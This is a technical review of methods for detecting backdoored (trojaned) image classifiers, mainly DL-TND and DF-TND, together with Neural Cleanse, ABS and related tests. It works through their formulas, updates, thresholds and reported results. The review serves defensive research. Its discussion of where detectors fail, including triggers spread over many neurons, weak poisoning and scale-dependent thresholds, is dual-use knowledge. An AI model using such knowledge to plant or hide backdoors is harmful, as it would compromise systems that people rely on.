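*Cassandra Detecting Trojaned Networks From Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives an upper limit on the size of the smallest patch that changes an image's class. If the trigger works on nearly every image, then for nearly every image this patch needs no more pixels than the trigger. A penalty on mask size favors the trigger by ruling out the faint, widespread changes that an ordinary attack would use, though it cannot rule out a still smaller patch for a particular image.

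How well the penalty rules out faint changes depends on the values the mask can take. If every entry is 0 or 1, the entries sum to 1,024 when every pixel of a 32-by-32 image is altered, against 16 for a 4-by-4 sticker. But the search also allows entries between 0 and 1, so changing each pixel by 2 on the scale of 0 to 255 takes entries of only about 0.01 to 0.02, for a total of roughly 8 to 16. A faint pattern over the whole image can therefore have a penalty no larger than the sticker's. The penalty still favours pixels where a unit of mask changes the logits most, so it encourages small patches but doesn't guarantee them.

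The penalty on mask size also has a different relative weight in the two searches. The universal search adds it to the summed loss over all the images, while a per-image search adds it to the loss on one image. With the same λ, the penalty therefore favors small patches more strongly in the per-image search. This could help the search find a compact trigger, but it could also lead to a smaller patch that exploits a peculiarity of the image.

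### A related test with some mathematics behind it

The closest thing to a proof concerns a different statistic, the expected transferability (ET). In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) consider networks with only two classes. They find a near-minimal perturbation that changes the label of one image, then check whether it also changes the label of another image from the same class. ET is the average probability that it does. Like the comparison in this section, ET depends on whether perturbations computed for single images share a common route.

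Two images X and Y drawn at random from the class are interchangeable, so the perturbation for X works on Y as often as the reverse. It follows that

$$\text{ET} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}})$$

where P_both is the chance that transfer succeeds in both directions and P_neither the chance that it fails in both. If neither direction works for more than half of the pairs, ET must be below ½.

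Xiang and colleagues expect this in clean networks. They tested it on one clean network for each of six datasets, using 50 pairs of images per network. For most pairs, the smallest perturbation that changed both images' labels was larger than the smallest one needed for either image alone. This suggests that the separate perturbations usually did not transfer and lends some support to the premise that clean networks lack a common route.

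They also prove the ½ limit for a simplified clean classifier, in which the two classes occupy perpendicular subspaces. If c is an image's position within its own class's subspace, the smallest perturbation that changes the image's label halves c and adds an equally long component in the other class's subspace. This perturbation also changes the label of an image at c′ only if c′ lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to c. Every other point in that ball is closer to the origin than c is, so a perturbation that works on a strong example of the class may work on a weaker one, but not the reverse. Because transfer cannot happen in both directions, ET cannot exceed ½.

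A backdoor changes this because one pattern can work for every image. Practical searches rarely find the smallest perturbation exactly, so Xiang and colleagues accept any perturbation whose size is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. They prove that ET equals 1 if the trigger works on every image of the class and its size is at most ε. The size limit is demanding because ε is usually small.

Their definition also covers larger triggers. The trigger counts as a solution for an image if it is at most ε larger than the smallest perturbation for that image, which makes the condition on the patches of size 9, 25 and 4 precise. Even when the trigger counts as a solution, the search may return a different one. Xiang and colleagues repeat the search from random starting points until four rounds in a row find no new transfers. Wang and colleagues describe a single perturbation for each image and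 class, so their per-image search can miss an available shortcut.

### A rival explanation

Based on the formulas, a high score could have another explanation, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss. The per-image perturbations have to send images to class k, but the universal one does not. A high similarity might show only that the universal perturbation happened to send its images to k as well.

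Two images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar penultimate representations, whatever caused the classification. If the network's head is a single layer, the logit for class k is the dot product of the representation and a fixed weight vector, plus a constant, so a representation that produces a high logit for k will usually have high values where those weights are high. Two stop signs that are both classified as speed limits would then share part of their representation, even if the backdoor caused one error and an ordinary adversarial change caused the other.

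The reverse could explain the low scores of other classes. Consider a ten-class network with a backdoor, one image per class, and a class k that is not the target. The trigger changes the network's predictions for eight of the nine images outside k, all except the one that already belongs to the target class. It also changes the prediction for the image of class k, which should stay the same. A small patch like the trigger therefore does what the search requires for eight of the ten images. The two failures may still outweigh the successes, because a success can lower the loss by at most τ while a failure can raise it by much more. But if the search settles on such a patch, the universal perturbation sends images to the target class while the per-image ones send them to k, and the similarity would be low simply because these classes differ.

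If this reading were correct, DL-TND could still detect backdoors, because a small patch that moves images from all other classes into one is suspicious in itself. But it would be closer to Neural Cleanse than its authors suggest, using the final class of the images where Neural Cleanse uses mask size. It would also be more likely to raise false alarms on clean networks with a dominant label or a strong natural trigger, because per-image perturbations towards that class would send images to the same class as the universal perturbation.

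### How to separate the two readings

One experiment would fix the destination class of the perturbed images. For every class k of some backdoored and some clean networks, a researcher would replace the universal search with one that must send images to k, leave the per-image searches unchanged, and compare only images that reach k under both perturbations. A shared destination could not explain the gap if the backdoor's target class still scored far above the rest, but it would explain most of the gap if the other classes rose to the same level.

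Real images of class k could also be used for comparison. If the two altered versions of a stop sign resemble each other much more than either resembles real speed limit signs, they share something besides their class.

A researcher who planted the backdoor can also measure the shortcut directly. Abad and colleagues compute a backdoor direction inside the network by averaging the representations of images with the trigger, subtracting the average for the same images without it, and scaling the result to length 1. One could then check whether universal and per-image perturbations both move an image along this direction.

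The check needs a correction because the backdoor direction is partly the direction of the target class. Abad and colleagues found that moving along it strongly raises the target class's logit and barely affects the others. The researcher would therefore first remove the part that also separates genuine images of the target class from other images, then look for agreement in what remains. Checking whether an image has reached the "backdoor region" would not help, since Abad and colleagues at one point define that region as every representation the head assigns to the target class.

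In a test close to the first experiment, Xiang and colleagues calculated DL-TND's similarity score for their two-class networks, where an image that changes class can only move to the other class. Among networks with the same dataset and design, the score generally separated target classes from non-target classes. So at least in these networks, the similarity reflected more than images moving to the same class, which alone should have given target and non-target classes similar scores.

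The comparison used patch triggers and two classes, so it doesn't show how much the destination contributes in a network with ten or 43 classes. The scores also varied so much with the dataset and the network's design that no single threshold suited all of them. A cosine of 0.8 might indicate a backdoor in one network and be ordinary in another.

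## Detection from no data by searching for unusually high activations

DL-TND needs an image from every class because it compares ways of moving images between classes. DF-TND, the data-free detector, starts from any image, even random noise, and alters it to maximize the activations of neurons in the penultimate layer. It checks the logits only after this alteration. If one class's logit has risen by a very large amount, DF-TND flags the network and names that class as the target.

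Wang and colleagues rely here on the earlier observation that certain neurons in a backdoored network respond unexpectedly strongly. They cite Neural Cleanse and *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) for this. Two of the second paper's authors also worked on DF-TND.

### What the two earlier works measured

Bolun Wang and colleagues, the Neural Cleanse team, ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of their six backdoored networks by how much the trigger changed their activation. They then averaged the activations of the top 1% over 1,000 randomly selected images, with and without a trigger:

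| Network | Clean images | Recovered trigger | Attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| Faces (public figures) | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

The attackers' triggers raised the average by a factor of 4 to 12, and the recovered triggers raised it by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 7. The attack still worked when the team kept only the top 1% of neurons and set the rest of the layer to zero. In the traffic-sign network, where the layer has 512 neurons, about five were enough.

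Kaidi Xu's team studied one AlexNet, an older image-classifier design, that they had trained on German traffic signs with a backdoor triggered by a small square. For the 128 neurons in its final convolutional layer, they calculated the sum of the activations, the square root of their summed squares, and the largest activation. The trigger raised all three, but raised the largest activation most.

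A trigger whose effect is concentrated in a few neurons would produce this result. Suppose the trigger raises one neuron's activation from 10 to 100 while the other 127 stay at 5. The largest value grows tenfold, but the sum rises only 14%, from 645 to 735.

Both teams measured what a trigger does inside a backdoored network, but DF-TND has to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. The table also overstates the contrast somewhat, because Bolun Wang's team chose the neurons for their large differences. Choosing the neurons that best separate stop signs from warning signs in a clean network would produce large differences too.

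*UNIT* (2024) compared networks with 11 kinds of backdoor to one clean network, using 1,000 images with the trigger and 1,000 without. Selected neurons in the backdoored networks responded much more strongly to the images with the trigger, while the clean network's activations were indistinguishable between the two sets. Some other input might still activate a clean network's neurons as strongly as the trigger does in a backdoored network, and DF-TND searches for such an input in whatever network it inspects.

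### The search and the verdict

The search starts from a seed image x and stamps it with a mask m and a pattern d, as in the earlier methods. It chooses m, d and a set of weights w to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x') \;-\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here x′ is the stamped image, r_i is the activation of the i-th of the n neurons in the penultimate representation, and w_i is that neuron's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the first term is a weighted average of the activations.

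λ is the penalty for each unit of mask. If λ is 2, a solid 4-by-4 sticker has a penalty of 32, so adding it improves the search objective only if it raises the weighted average by more than 32.

This formula doesn't include a class, so DF-TND needs only one search per seed image, however many classes the network distinguishes. Wang and colleagues ran the optimisation for 5,000 iterations.

With N seed images, the inspector then calculates how much each class's logit has risen on average:

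$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_k(x_i') - f_k(x_i)\big]$$

If L_k reaches a threshold T for some class k, DF-TND classifies the network as backdoored, with k as the target class. Suppose two searches raise the speed-limit logit from 0.5 to 9.5 and from 1 to 12. The rises are 9 and 11, so L for that class is 10.

The logits show which class a strongly activated neuron pushes the network toward. Suppose the head is a single layer, and a neuron has a weight of 3 to the speed-limit logit and −2 to the stop logit. Raising the neuron's activation by 200 would add 600 to the speed-limit logit and subtract 400 from the stop logit.

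Averaging over seeds also gives a class a higher score when several searches raise it. If three searches each raise the same class by 9, its average increase is 9, but if each raises a different class by 9, the average increase for each of those classes is only 3.

In an example with ten images, Wang and colleagues found that the target class's logit rose by at least 600 in a backdoored network, while no logit in a clean network rose by more than 10. For the stop sign with logits of 7.1 for "stop" and 2.3 for "speed limit", a rise of 5 in the speed-limit logit would have been enough to change the answer. DF-TND therefore measures how much an input can raise a class's logit, which may be much more than the attacker's trigger raises it.

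### One neuron takes all the weight

Wang and colleagues let the search adjust the weights so that nobody has to pick out the neurons related to the backdoor by hand. With equal weights, the search would maximise the plain average of all activations, and a backdoor that works through five of 512 neurons would hardly affect that average.

The adjustment is more drastic than it sounds. For any fixed set of activations, the objective is linear in the weights, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest entry. With activations of 5, 2 and 1, equal weights give 2.67, weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 give 4.4, and putting all the weight on the first neuron gives 5, the maximum. Unless several neurons tie for first place, the best choice is always to ignore all but the strongest one. At its optimum, the search is therefore maximising

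$$\max_i\, r_i(x') \;-\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Activations in these layers usually can't be negative, so the first term is the largest activation, which was the summary that responded most to the trigger in Kaidi Xu's experiment. In effect, DF-TND looks for a small change to the input that makes this value as large as possible.

Wang and colleagues also propose a second search. After the first, the inspector picks the neuron with the largest activation or the largest weight and maximises its activation alone. In a test on ten noise images, the second search increased the largest rise in the target class's logit from 600 to 2,500 and the largest fall in another class's logit from 600 to 1,500.

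At its optimum, the first search would already have been maximising a single neuron, so the refinement could have added little unless it dropped the penalty on mask size. The fourfold increase suggests that the first search stopped before reaching its optimum, with some weight still on other neurons, or that the penalty had limited the rise it found. Wang and colleagues show the increase only on a backdoored network. The refinement could also increase the rises in clean networks, so a larger rise for the target class doesn't establish that the two kinds of network become easier to tell apart.

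### The updates step by step

Both detectors use proximal gradient updates. Each update takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, then applies an exact correction for the penalty and the allowed range. DF-TND updates the mask, the pattern and the weights in turn. Below, S is the weighted average of activations and η is the step size.

For a mask entry, the first move gives

$$a_i = m_i + \eta\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial m_i}$$

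The correction then looks for a value that is small but stays close to a_i. It minimises

$$\lambda\, m_i + \frac{(m_i - a_i)^2}{2\eta}$$

over the range from 0 to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives m_i = a_i − ηλ, so the correction subtracts ηλ and clips the result to the range. If ηλ is 0.05, an entry of 0.30 becomes 0.25, one of 0.04 becomes 0, and one of 1.20 becomes 1. (The published formula also contains a sign and an absolute value, but they make no difference when mask entries can't be negative.)

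The subtraction happens at every iteration, so a mask entry between 0 and 1 keeps its value only if the gradient raises it by 0.05 each time. The pixel must therefore keep contributing enough to offset the penalty λ. Entries for pixels that contribute too little end at exactly 0, which makes the masks sparse.

The search does not penalize the pattern. It moves each pixel value in the direction that raises S and clips it to the range from 0 to 255, so a value of 262 becomes 255.

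The weights need a different correction because they have to add up to 1. The search first adds η times each neuron's activation to its weight. It then subtracts the same number from every weight and sets negative results to 0, choosing the number so that the final weights add up to 1. Suppose the first step produces (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), which adds up to 1.4. Subtracting 0.15 gives 0.75, 0.25 and −0.05, so the new weights are (0.75, 0.25, 0). Dividing by the total instead would have given about (0.64, 0.29, 0.07), leaving the third neuron with a positive weight.

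Repeating this update shows how quickly one neuron can win. Take activations fixed at 5, 2 and 1, a step size of 0.1 and equal starting weights:

| Update | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a real search, the activations change because the picture changes along with the weights. A neuron with weight 0 no longer influences how the search alters the picture, and it regains weight only if its activation happens to rise for other reasons. Neurons that serve a backdoor tend to have low activations until the trigger appears. If the weights change much faster than the picture, the search could drop those neurons before the picture contains anything like a trigger, and settle on whichever neuron the seed image already activated. Small steps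 for the weights reduce this risk, and running the search from several different seeds gives more than one chance to find a backdoor.

DL-TND updates its mask and pattern in the same way, except that it lowers its attack losses instead of raising S, and it has no weights to adjust.

Anyone who implements DF-TND directly from the formulas could get the sign of the weight update wrong. Wang and colleagues write all the updates in terms of a loss F that the search minimises. The mask and pattern updates subtract F's gradient, but the weight update adds it. If F were minus the weighted average throughout, the weights would move towards the weakest neurons, so the weight update matches the stated goal only if F there means the weighted average itself.

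### What the recovered patterns look like

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier design, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, using a small cross as the trigger. They ran the search from three photographs and one noise image, and the trigger's shape was visible in the resulting changes. For a clean network of the same design, the changes looked like random noise. The researchers report the same contrast for networks trained on nine ImageNet classes.

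The recovered patterns did not match the trigger exactly, and some had a different colour or appeared elsewhere in the image. When the researchers moved the trigger, the recovered pattern moved too, though not always to the same place. When they enlarged the trigger from 3 by 3 pixels to 9 by 9, the recovered pattern covered a larger area. A higher λ made the patterns sparser, but the trigger still appeared in them.

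They suggest that convolution shifts and enlarges the patterns. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so it responds to a cross in one corner much as it does to a cross in another. ResNet-50 then averages over positions before its last layer, which discards most of the information about where the cross was. A bigger pattern, or several copies of it, can raise that average further, so the search may enlarge the trigger if the penalty is small enough.

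These pictures are the best evidence that the search finds the backdoor itself. A cross is not a feature of any CIFAR-10 class, and a search that started from noise would be unlikely to produce one unless the network had learned it from poisoned images. A high logit alone could much more easily have another explanation.

However, the comparison is visual, and the researchers knew which shape to look for. An inspector who sees a reddish blob when examining an unfamiliar network doesn't. DF-TND's verdict depends only on the rise in the logits, not on the picture.

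### Ordinary features can also drive neurons hard

A neuron that recognises a distinctive part of a class should respond strongly to that part and raise the class's logit. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which stimulates individual neurons to detect backdoors, reports that such neurons can raise one class's output in the same way as neurons that a backdoor has taken over. It therefore treats a high response only as a reason for suspicion. It then searches for a trigger that produces the response, and declares a backdoor only if this trigger consistently sends images of other classes to the suspected target.

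They also show that a search for a trigger can find an ordinary feature of the class instead. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to classify any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane, then applied Neural Cleanse to the airplane class. Depending on the random starting point, the search recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of cases and a pattern that probably represented wings in the other 40%. For the deer class, which had no backdoor, it recovered something like antlers. Neural Cleanse searches for a change of class and DF-TND searches for high activations, but DF-TND could also find wings instead of the trigger if the network has neurons that detect them.

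Unlike methods that stimulate neurons directly, DF-TND changes only the input, so it can't find an activation that no image would produce. But it lacks the final check in ABS. An inspector could add a similar check without collecting data by copying the mask and pattern found on one noise image onto the others and measuring the logits again. A trigger for a class-agnostic backdoor should still raise the target class's logit on those images, while a change that depends on its own seed image should not.

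That check would not rule out natural triggers. The small patch that fooled an ImageNet classifier with no known poisoning could work on many seeds too. If it also strongly activates a neuron, DF-TND could flag the network as Trojaned.

*BAN* (2024) judges neurons by the class they push images toward rather than by how strongly they respond. It adds noise to the neurons, with the noise chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. According to *BAN*, noise on ordinary neurons spreads the errors evenly over the classes, while noise on backdoor neurons tends to send images to the target class. DF-TND's comparison of logits uses similar information, but BAN needs clean images to measure the errors.

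### Activations have no common scale

The table of activations shows that a value that is high for one network may be normal for another. In the YouTube face network, the selected neurons averaged 137 on clean images, which is more than the neurons of four of the other networks reached with the trigger present. Bolun Wang and colleagues considered looking for anomalies in internal activations but decided against it because they thought it would be difficult to find a rule that worked across networks.

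Activations can also differ between networks that behave identically. In most image classifiers, a neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or 0 if that total is negative. Doubling those weights and the constant doubles the neuron's activation, and halving the weights that lead out of the neuron cancels the change. The network still gives the same logits for every image, but activating that neuron now adds twice as much to the objective that DF-TND's search maximizes, while λ stays the same. The search may therefore produce a larger mask or activate a different neuron.

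The final logits have the same weakness. Multiplying every weight and constant in the last layer by 60 turns a rise of 10 into a rise of 600 for the same altered image. The highest-scoring class stays the same for every image, although the probabilities calculated from the logits become more extreme. The difference between 10 and 600 in the example is therefore meaningful only if the two networks produce logits on similar scales, as they presumably do.

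The mask-size penalty λ might account for part of that difference. Suppose even the most efficient change to the picture raises a clean network's strongest neuron by less than λ per unit of mask. The search would then leave the picture almost untouched and find only a tiny rise, whereas a backdoor trigger that exceeded this threshold would produce a very large one. Wang and colleagues varied λ and published the resulting patterns but not the logit rises, so it isn't clear how much the difference depends on λ.

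Wang and colleagues' code lets the user set the sparsity parameter and the threshold T. They report that a wide range of thresholds works, and their detection scores were nearly perfect, but both results come from networks they trained themselves. A user with a single downloaded network still needs other networks to set the threshold, and training clean reference networks requires the data that DF-TND was meant to make unnecessary.

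Comparing the classes with one another would remove the effect of scale, because multiplying all the logits by 60 also multiplies every L_k by 60. But one class could stand out in a clean network too. For example, if every search ended on the same wing detector, the airplane class would have a higher L_k than the others.

### Backdoors spread over many neurons

The search works best if at least one neuron responds to the trigger more strongly than any neuron responds to ordinary features. ABS makes a similar assumption, that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's output, and warns that this may fail for more advanced attacks. Searching over groups of neurons would take much more computation because there are so many possible groups.

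Pruning experiments show that backdoors are less concentrated than the 1% figure suggests. The top 1% of neurons were enough to keep the attack working, but Bolun Wang's team had to remove about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of the traffic-sign network to bring the attack's success rate close to zero. Lower-ranked neurons could evidently sustain the attack without the top ones.

Removing the most active neurons also failed to eliminate the backdoor in Kaidi Xu and colleagues' AlexNet. They removed neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, starting at 32.3, the highest value they had seen on clean images. At that threshold, the attack still usually worked. Lowering the threshold to 7 reduced the attack's success rate from 81.61% to 48.42% and reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.7 percentage points. At 6, the success rate was still 42.99%, while accuracy had fallen from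 96.91% to 91.38%. Much of the backdoor must have depended on neurons whose activations on the trigger were not unusually high.

Different inputs can also activate a backdoor through different neurons. Bolun Wang's team compared the top 1% of neurons for the attacker's trigger with the top 1% for the recovered one. In the four face, digit and sign networks trained on ordinary poisoned data, 58% to 89% of the neurons on either list were on both. In the two face networks whose attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons, only 10% and 12% were.

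Redundancy alone doesn't defeat DF-TND, because the search needs only one neuron that stands out. Redundancy may even help, since several neurons could then reveal the backdoor.

The difficult case is a backdoor that moderately activates many neurons. For example, a penultimate representation might have 100 neurons, each with an activation of 1 and a connection strength of 0.5 to the class it serves. A trigger raises 40 of them to 4, which adds 40 × 3 × 0.5 = 60 to the target's logit. An ordinary feature of another class raises a single neuron to 9, which adds only 4 to that class's logit. The backdoor has 15 times the effect on the output, but a search that puts all its weight on one neuron ranks the ordinary feature higher because its highest activation is 9, compared with 4 for the backdoor.

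With equal weights, the same search would score the trigger higher, because the trigger raises the average activation by 1.2 instead of 0.08. The adjustable weights help DF-TND find a backdoor concentrated in a few neurons, but they can steer the search away from one spread over many. Fu and colleagues later found DF-TND ineffective on class-specific backdoors and unreliable on small networks. Their method avoids the choice between equal and adjustable weights by searching for inputs to the head that favour a given class, instead of images that activate a given neuron.

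## What the 2020 experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested DL-TND on 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks, and DF-TND on ten of each. They trained all the networks themselves, so they knew which ones had a backdoor. The DL-TND test covered three designs (ResNet-50, VGG16 and AlexNet) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, 43 classes of German traffic signs, and nine classes from ImageNet).

The triggers were dots, crosses and triangles on the smaller images and watermarks on the ImageNet pictures. Some networks had two backdoors, with a dot for one target class and a cross for another. The researchers poisoned 10% to 12% of the training images, and every backdoor worked on at least 98.6% of test images. The backdoored networks were about as accurate as the clean ones, so the detectors could not have succeeded just by spotting poorly trained networks. The least accurate backdoored network classified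 90.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.6% for the least accurate clean one. On traffic signs, the figures were 93.0% and 92.5%.

These were strong, class-agnostic backdoors, which fit the shortcut hypothesis best. The results therefore show how well the detectors work under favourable conditions.

### Five images per class, or one

In its main runs, DL-TND used five images per class on CIFAR-10 (50 in total) and ImageNet (45), and two per class on traffic signs (86). Over all 170 networks, the AUROC was between 0.99 and 1, whether the detection index was the 25th percentile, the median or the 75th percentile of the similarity scores.

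The claim that one image per class is enough is based on a separate experiment with the CIFAR-10 networks. Using the median, Wang and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.96 with one image per class, 0.98 with two and 1 with five. If they used all 40 backdoored and 40 clean CIFAR-10 networks, an AUROC of 0.96 means that in about 64 of the 1,600 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, the clean network was ranked as more likely to have a backdoor.

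An improvement with more images makes sense because a few failed searches then have less effect on the index. The index for each CIFAR-10 class is the median of nine similarity scores with one image per class and of 45 with five.

The experiment supports the one-image claim for CIFAR-10, but Wang and colleagues don't report the same experiment for traffic signs or ImageNet. They give only the AUROC, not the number of false alarms at a fixed threshold, and don't report whether different images would have changed the result.

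### A fixed threshold and a comparison with Neural Cleanse

With a threshold of 0.7 on the similarity score, DL-TND classified 166 of the 170 networks correctly. Wang and colleagues also ran it with an automatic outlier rule in place of the threshold, and ran Neural Cleanse on the same networks. The table gives the number of correct verdicts:

| Networks | DL-TND, threshold 0.7 | DL-TND, outlier rule | Neural Cleanse |
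|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 clean | 40 | 32 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, 40 backdoored | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| Traffic signs, 30 clean | 30 | 23 | 21 |
| Traffic signs, 30 backdoored | 29 | 30 | 18 |
| ImageNet, 15 clean | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| ImageNet, 15 backdoored | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| All 85 clean | 84 | 67 | 54 |
| All 85 backdoored | 82 | 74 | 48 |

Neural Cleanse did worst on the backdoored ImageNet networks, detecting four of 15. The watermark triggers in these networks were more spread out than the dots and crosses, and tests based on trigger size are known to be weak against large triggers.

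Its results on the other datasets are also much worse than in its own paper, where it detected all six backdoors without flagging a clean network. Wang and colleagues don't report how many images they gave it, whereas its developers had generally used the full training set.

Another team's results support the low figures for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, but suggest that the traffic-sign figures may understate how well it can perform. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, tested Neural Cleanse at a setting that should produce a 5% false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified only 60% of clean networks and 55% of networks with a class-agnostic backdoor. On traffic signs, it correctly classified 90% and 85%, compared with 70% and 60% in Wang and colleagues' counts.

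The comparison at a threshold of 0.7 is uneven because Neural Cleanse had to use its automatic rule while DL-TND had a chosen threshold. When both use the automatic rule, DL-TND classifies 141 networks correctly and Neural Cleanse classifies 102. DL-TND is still clearly better, but its lead shrinks from 64 networks to 39.

### The automatic outlier rule

The rule is a version of the one that Neural Cleanse applies to mask sizes, and its unit of spread is based on the median absolute deviation (MAD). If I_k is the detection index of class k and Ĩ the median of all the indices, the anomaly score of class k is

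$$a_k = \frac{|I_k - \tilde I|}{1.4826\cdot \operatorname{median}_j |I_j - \tilde I|}$$

and the rule flags the network if any class scores above 2. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median. Multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, therefore turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation.

Suppose a network has five classes with indices of 0.97, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20. The median is 0.15, and the classes' distances from it are 0.82, 0.05, 0, 0.10 and 0.05. The median distance is 0.05, which makes the unit of spread 0.074. The first class scores 0.82 / 0.074, or about 11, far above the cut-off of 2. The other classes all score below 1.4.

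If the first index is 0.30 instead of 0.97, the median and the unit stay the same and the first class scores 2.02, so the rule still flags the network. This happens because the other four classes lie close together, even though a similarity of 0.30 is far below the threshold of 0.7. A clean network can cause a false alarm in this way.

The rule can also miss an obvious target. With indices of 0.97, 0.10, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.30, the median is 0.30 and the unit is 0.37, so the first class scores only 1.8. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, even a target class with an index near 1 can score low when the other indices are widely spread.

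The cut-off of 2 is less strict than it looks. Bolun Wang and colleagues give a class above it a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to one class, but a network has many classes, and one of them is enough to set off the alarm. For normally distributed scores, about 2.3% lie more than two units above the median. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

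$$1 - 0.977^{10} \approx 21\%$$

and for 43 classes it is 63%.

The false alarm rates on clean networks only partly match this estimate. DL-TND with the outlier rule raised false alarms on 20% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks and 20% of the clean ImageNet networks, close to the estimated 21% for ten classes and 19% for nine. On traffic signs, the rate was 23%, far below the estimated 63%, so the scores there can't have behaved like independent normal ones. The published rule also counts unusually low scores, which would raise the estimates to 37% for CIFAR-10, 34% for ImageNet and 86% for traffic signs. The close match on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may therefore be partly luck.

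Xiang and colleagues raise the cut-off as the number N of scores grows:

$$\theta = \Phi^{-1}\big((1-\beta)^{1/N}\big)$$

Here β is the acceptable false alarm rate for the whole network, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a β of 5%, the cut-off is about 2.6 with ten scores and 3.0 with 43. The class that scored 11 would still be flagged, but the one that scored 2.02 would not. A higher cut-off also misses more backdoors. Wang and colleagues did not publish the individual scores, so we can't calculate how many of their 74 detections would still exceed the cut-off.

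*No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a contest entry, sets aside the class with the highest score so that a suspected target doesn't affect the estimate of what is normal. It then fits an exponential distribution to the other classes' scores and flags the network if the highest score has a probability below 0.08 under that distribution. This rule still depended on networks whose status was known, because the contestants chose the exponential for separating clean from backdoored networks better than the other distributions they tried.

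### DF-TND on twenty networks

Wang and colleagues tested DF-TND on ten backdoored and ten clean networks trained on CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet selection, using 1,000 seed images. The overall AUROC was 0.99 whether the seeds were clean photographs or random noise.

Ten backdoored and ten clean networks form only 100 pairs, so one misordered pair lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.99. When the searches started from noise, the AUROC was also 0.99 on each dataset separately. If Wang and colleagues had split the 20 networks evenly between the two datasets and given each network one score, each dataset would have had only 25 pairs, and one misordered pair would have lowered its AUROC to 0.96. They probably either had ten networks of each kind per dataset or scored each seed image separately. If they scored each image separately, the AUROC would reflect 20,000 results, but a thousand searches on one network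 still show only how that network behaves.

Wang and colleagues recommend thresholds from 55 to 400, which they report detected more than 85% of backdoored networks and cleared over 90% of clean ones across the whole test. The gap between the two kinds of network looks smaller here than in their example of one backdoored and one clean network, where any threshold between 10 and 600 would have worked.

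Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of alarms, so in that range the detection rate is lowest at 400 and the false alarm rate is highest at 55. If the reported percentages are close to those extremes, almost 15% of backdoored cases were below 400, and almost 10% of clean ones were above 55. The two groups were well separated, but some cases were much less clear than the example.

### Weaker backdoors and poisoned images with correct labels

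Both detectors did worse when the backdoor worked less often. Wang and colleagues made weaker backdoors by poisoning fewer training images:

| Share of images poisoned | Average attack success rate | AUROC of DL-TND | AUROC of DF-TND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The shortcut hypothesis predicts this result, because a trigger that works on 30% of images no longer sends almost every input to the target class. A search may still find a stronger version of the trigger, which could explain why DL-TND remained well above chance.

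The choice of percentile may matter more here than for strong backdoors. If the shortcut works on only 30% of images, the median similarity comes from an image where it fails, while the 75th percentile could still come from one where it works. Wang and colleagues don't report which percentile they used for these networks.

A backdoor that works 30% of the time can still be dangerous, for example if a sticker makes a car misread three stop signs in ten. Poisoning one image in 200 is also less conspicuous than poisoning one in ten. Wang and colleagues did not test the two detectors against backdoors that were deliberately weakened or otherwise designed to evade them.

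DF-TND also reached an AUROC of 0.92 on a set of 40 networks, 20 of which had been attacked with the clean-label method of *Poison Frogs*. This is surprisingly good, because that attack plants no trigger, and the shortcut hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why a search from noise should detect it.

Wang and colleagues offer no specific explanation. The poisoned images may have changed some neurons enough to produce large activations, or the two groups of networks may have differed in some other way. One could test this by training more networks with the same procedure and the same number of extra images, all of them harmless. If DF-TND scored these networks as high as the poisoned ones, it would be responding to the training procedure and not to the attack.

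### Where the thresholds came from

Wang and colleagues report that thresholds from 0.54 to 0.896 worked for DL-TND and thresholds from 55 to 400 worked for DF-TND. Both ranges come from the networks on which they measured performance, and they do not describe a separate set of networks for choosing the thresholds. DL-TND's best result used a threshold of 0.7, near the middle of its range.

Choosing a single threshold from 170 networks probably exaggerates DL-TND's accuracy only slightly for new networks of the same kind, because adjusting one number leaves little room to fit accidental features of the data. Networks with a different design, dataset or training procedure are a greater problem, because their similarity scores or logit rises may be on a different scale.

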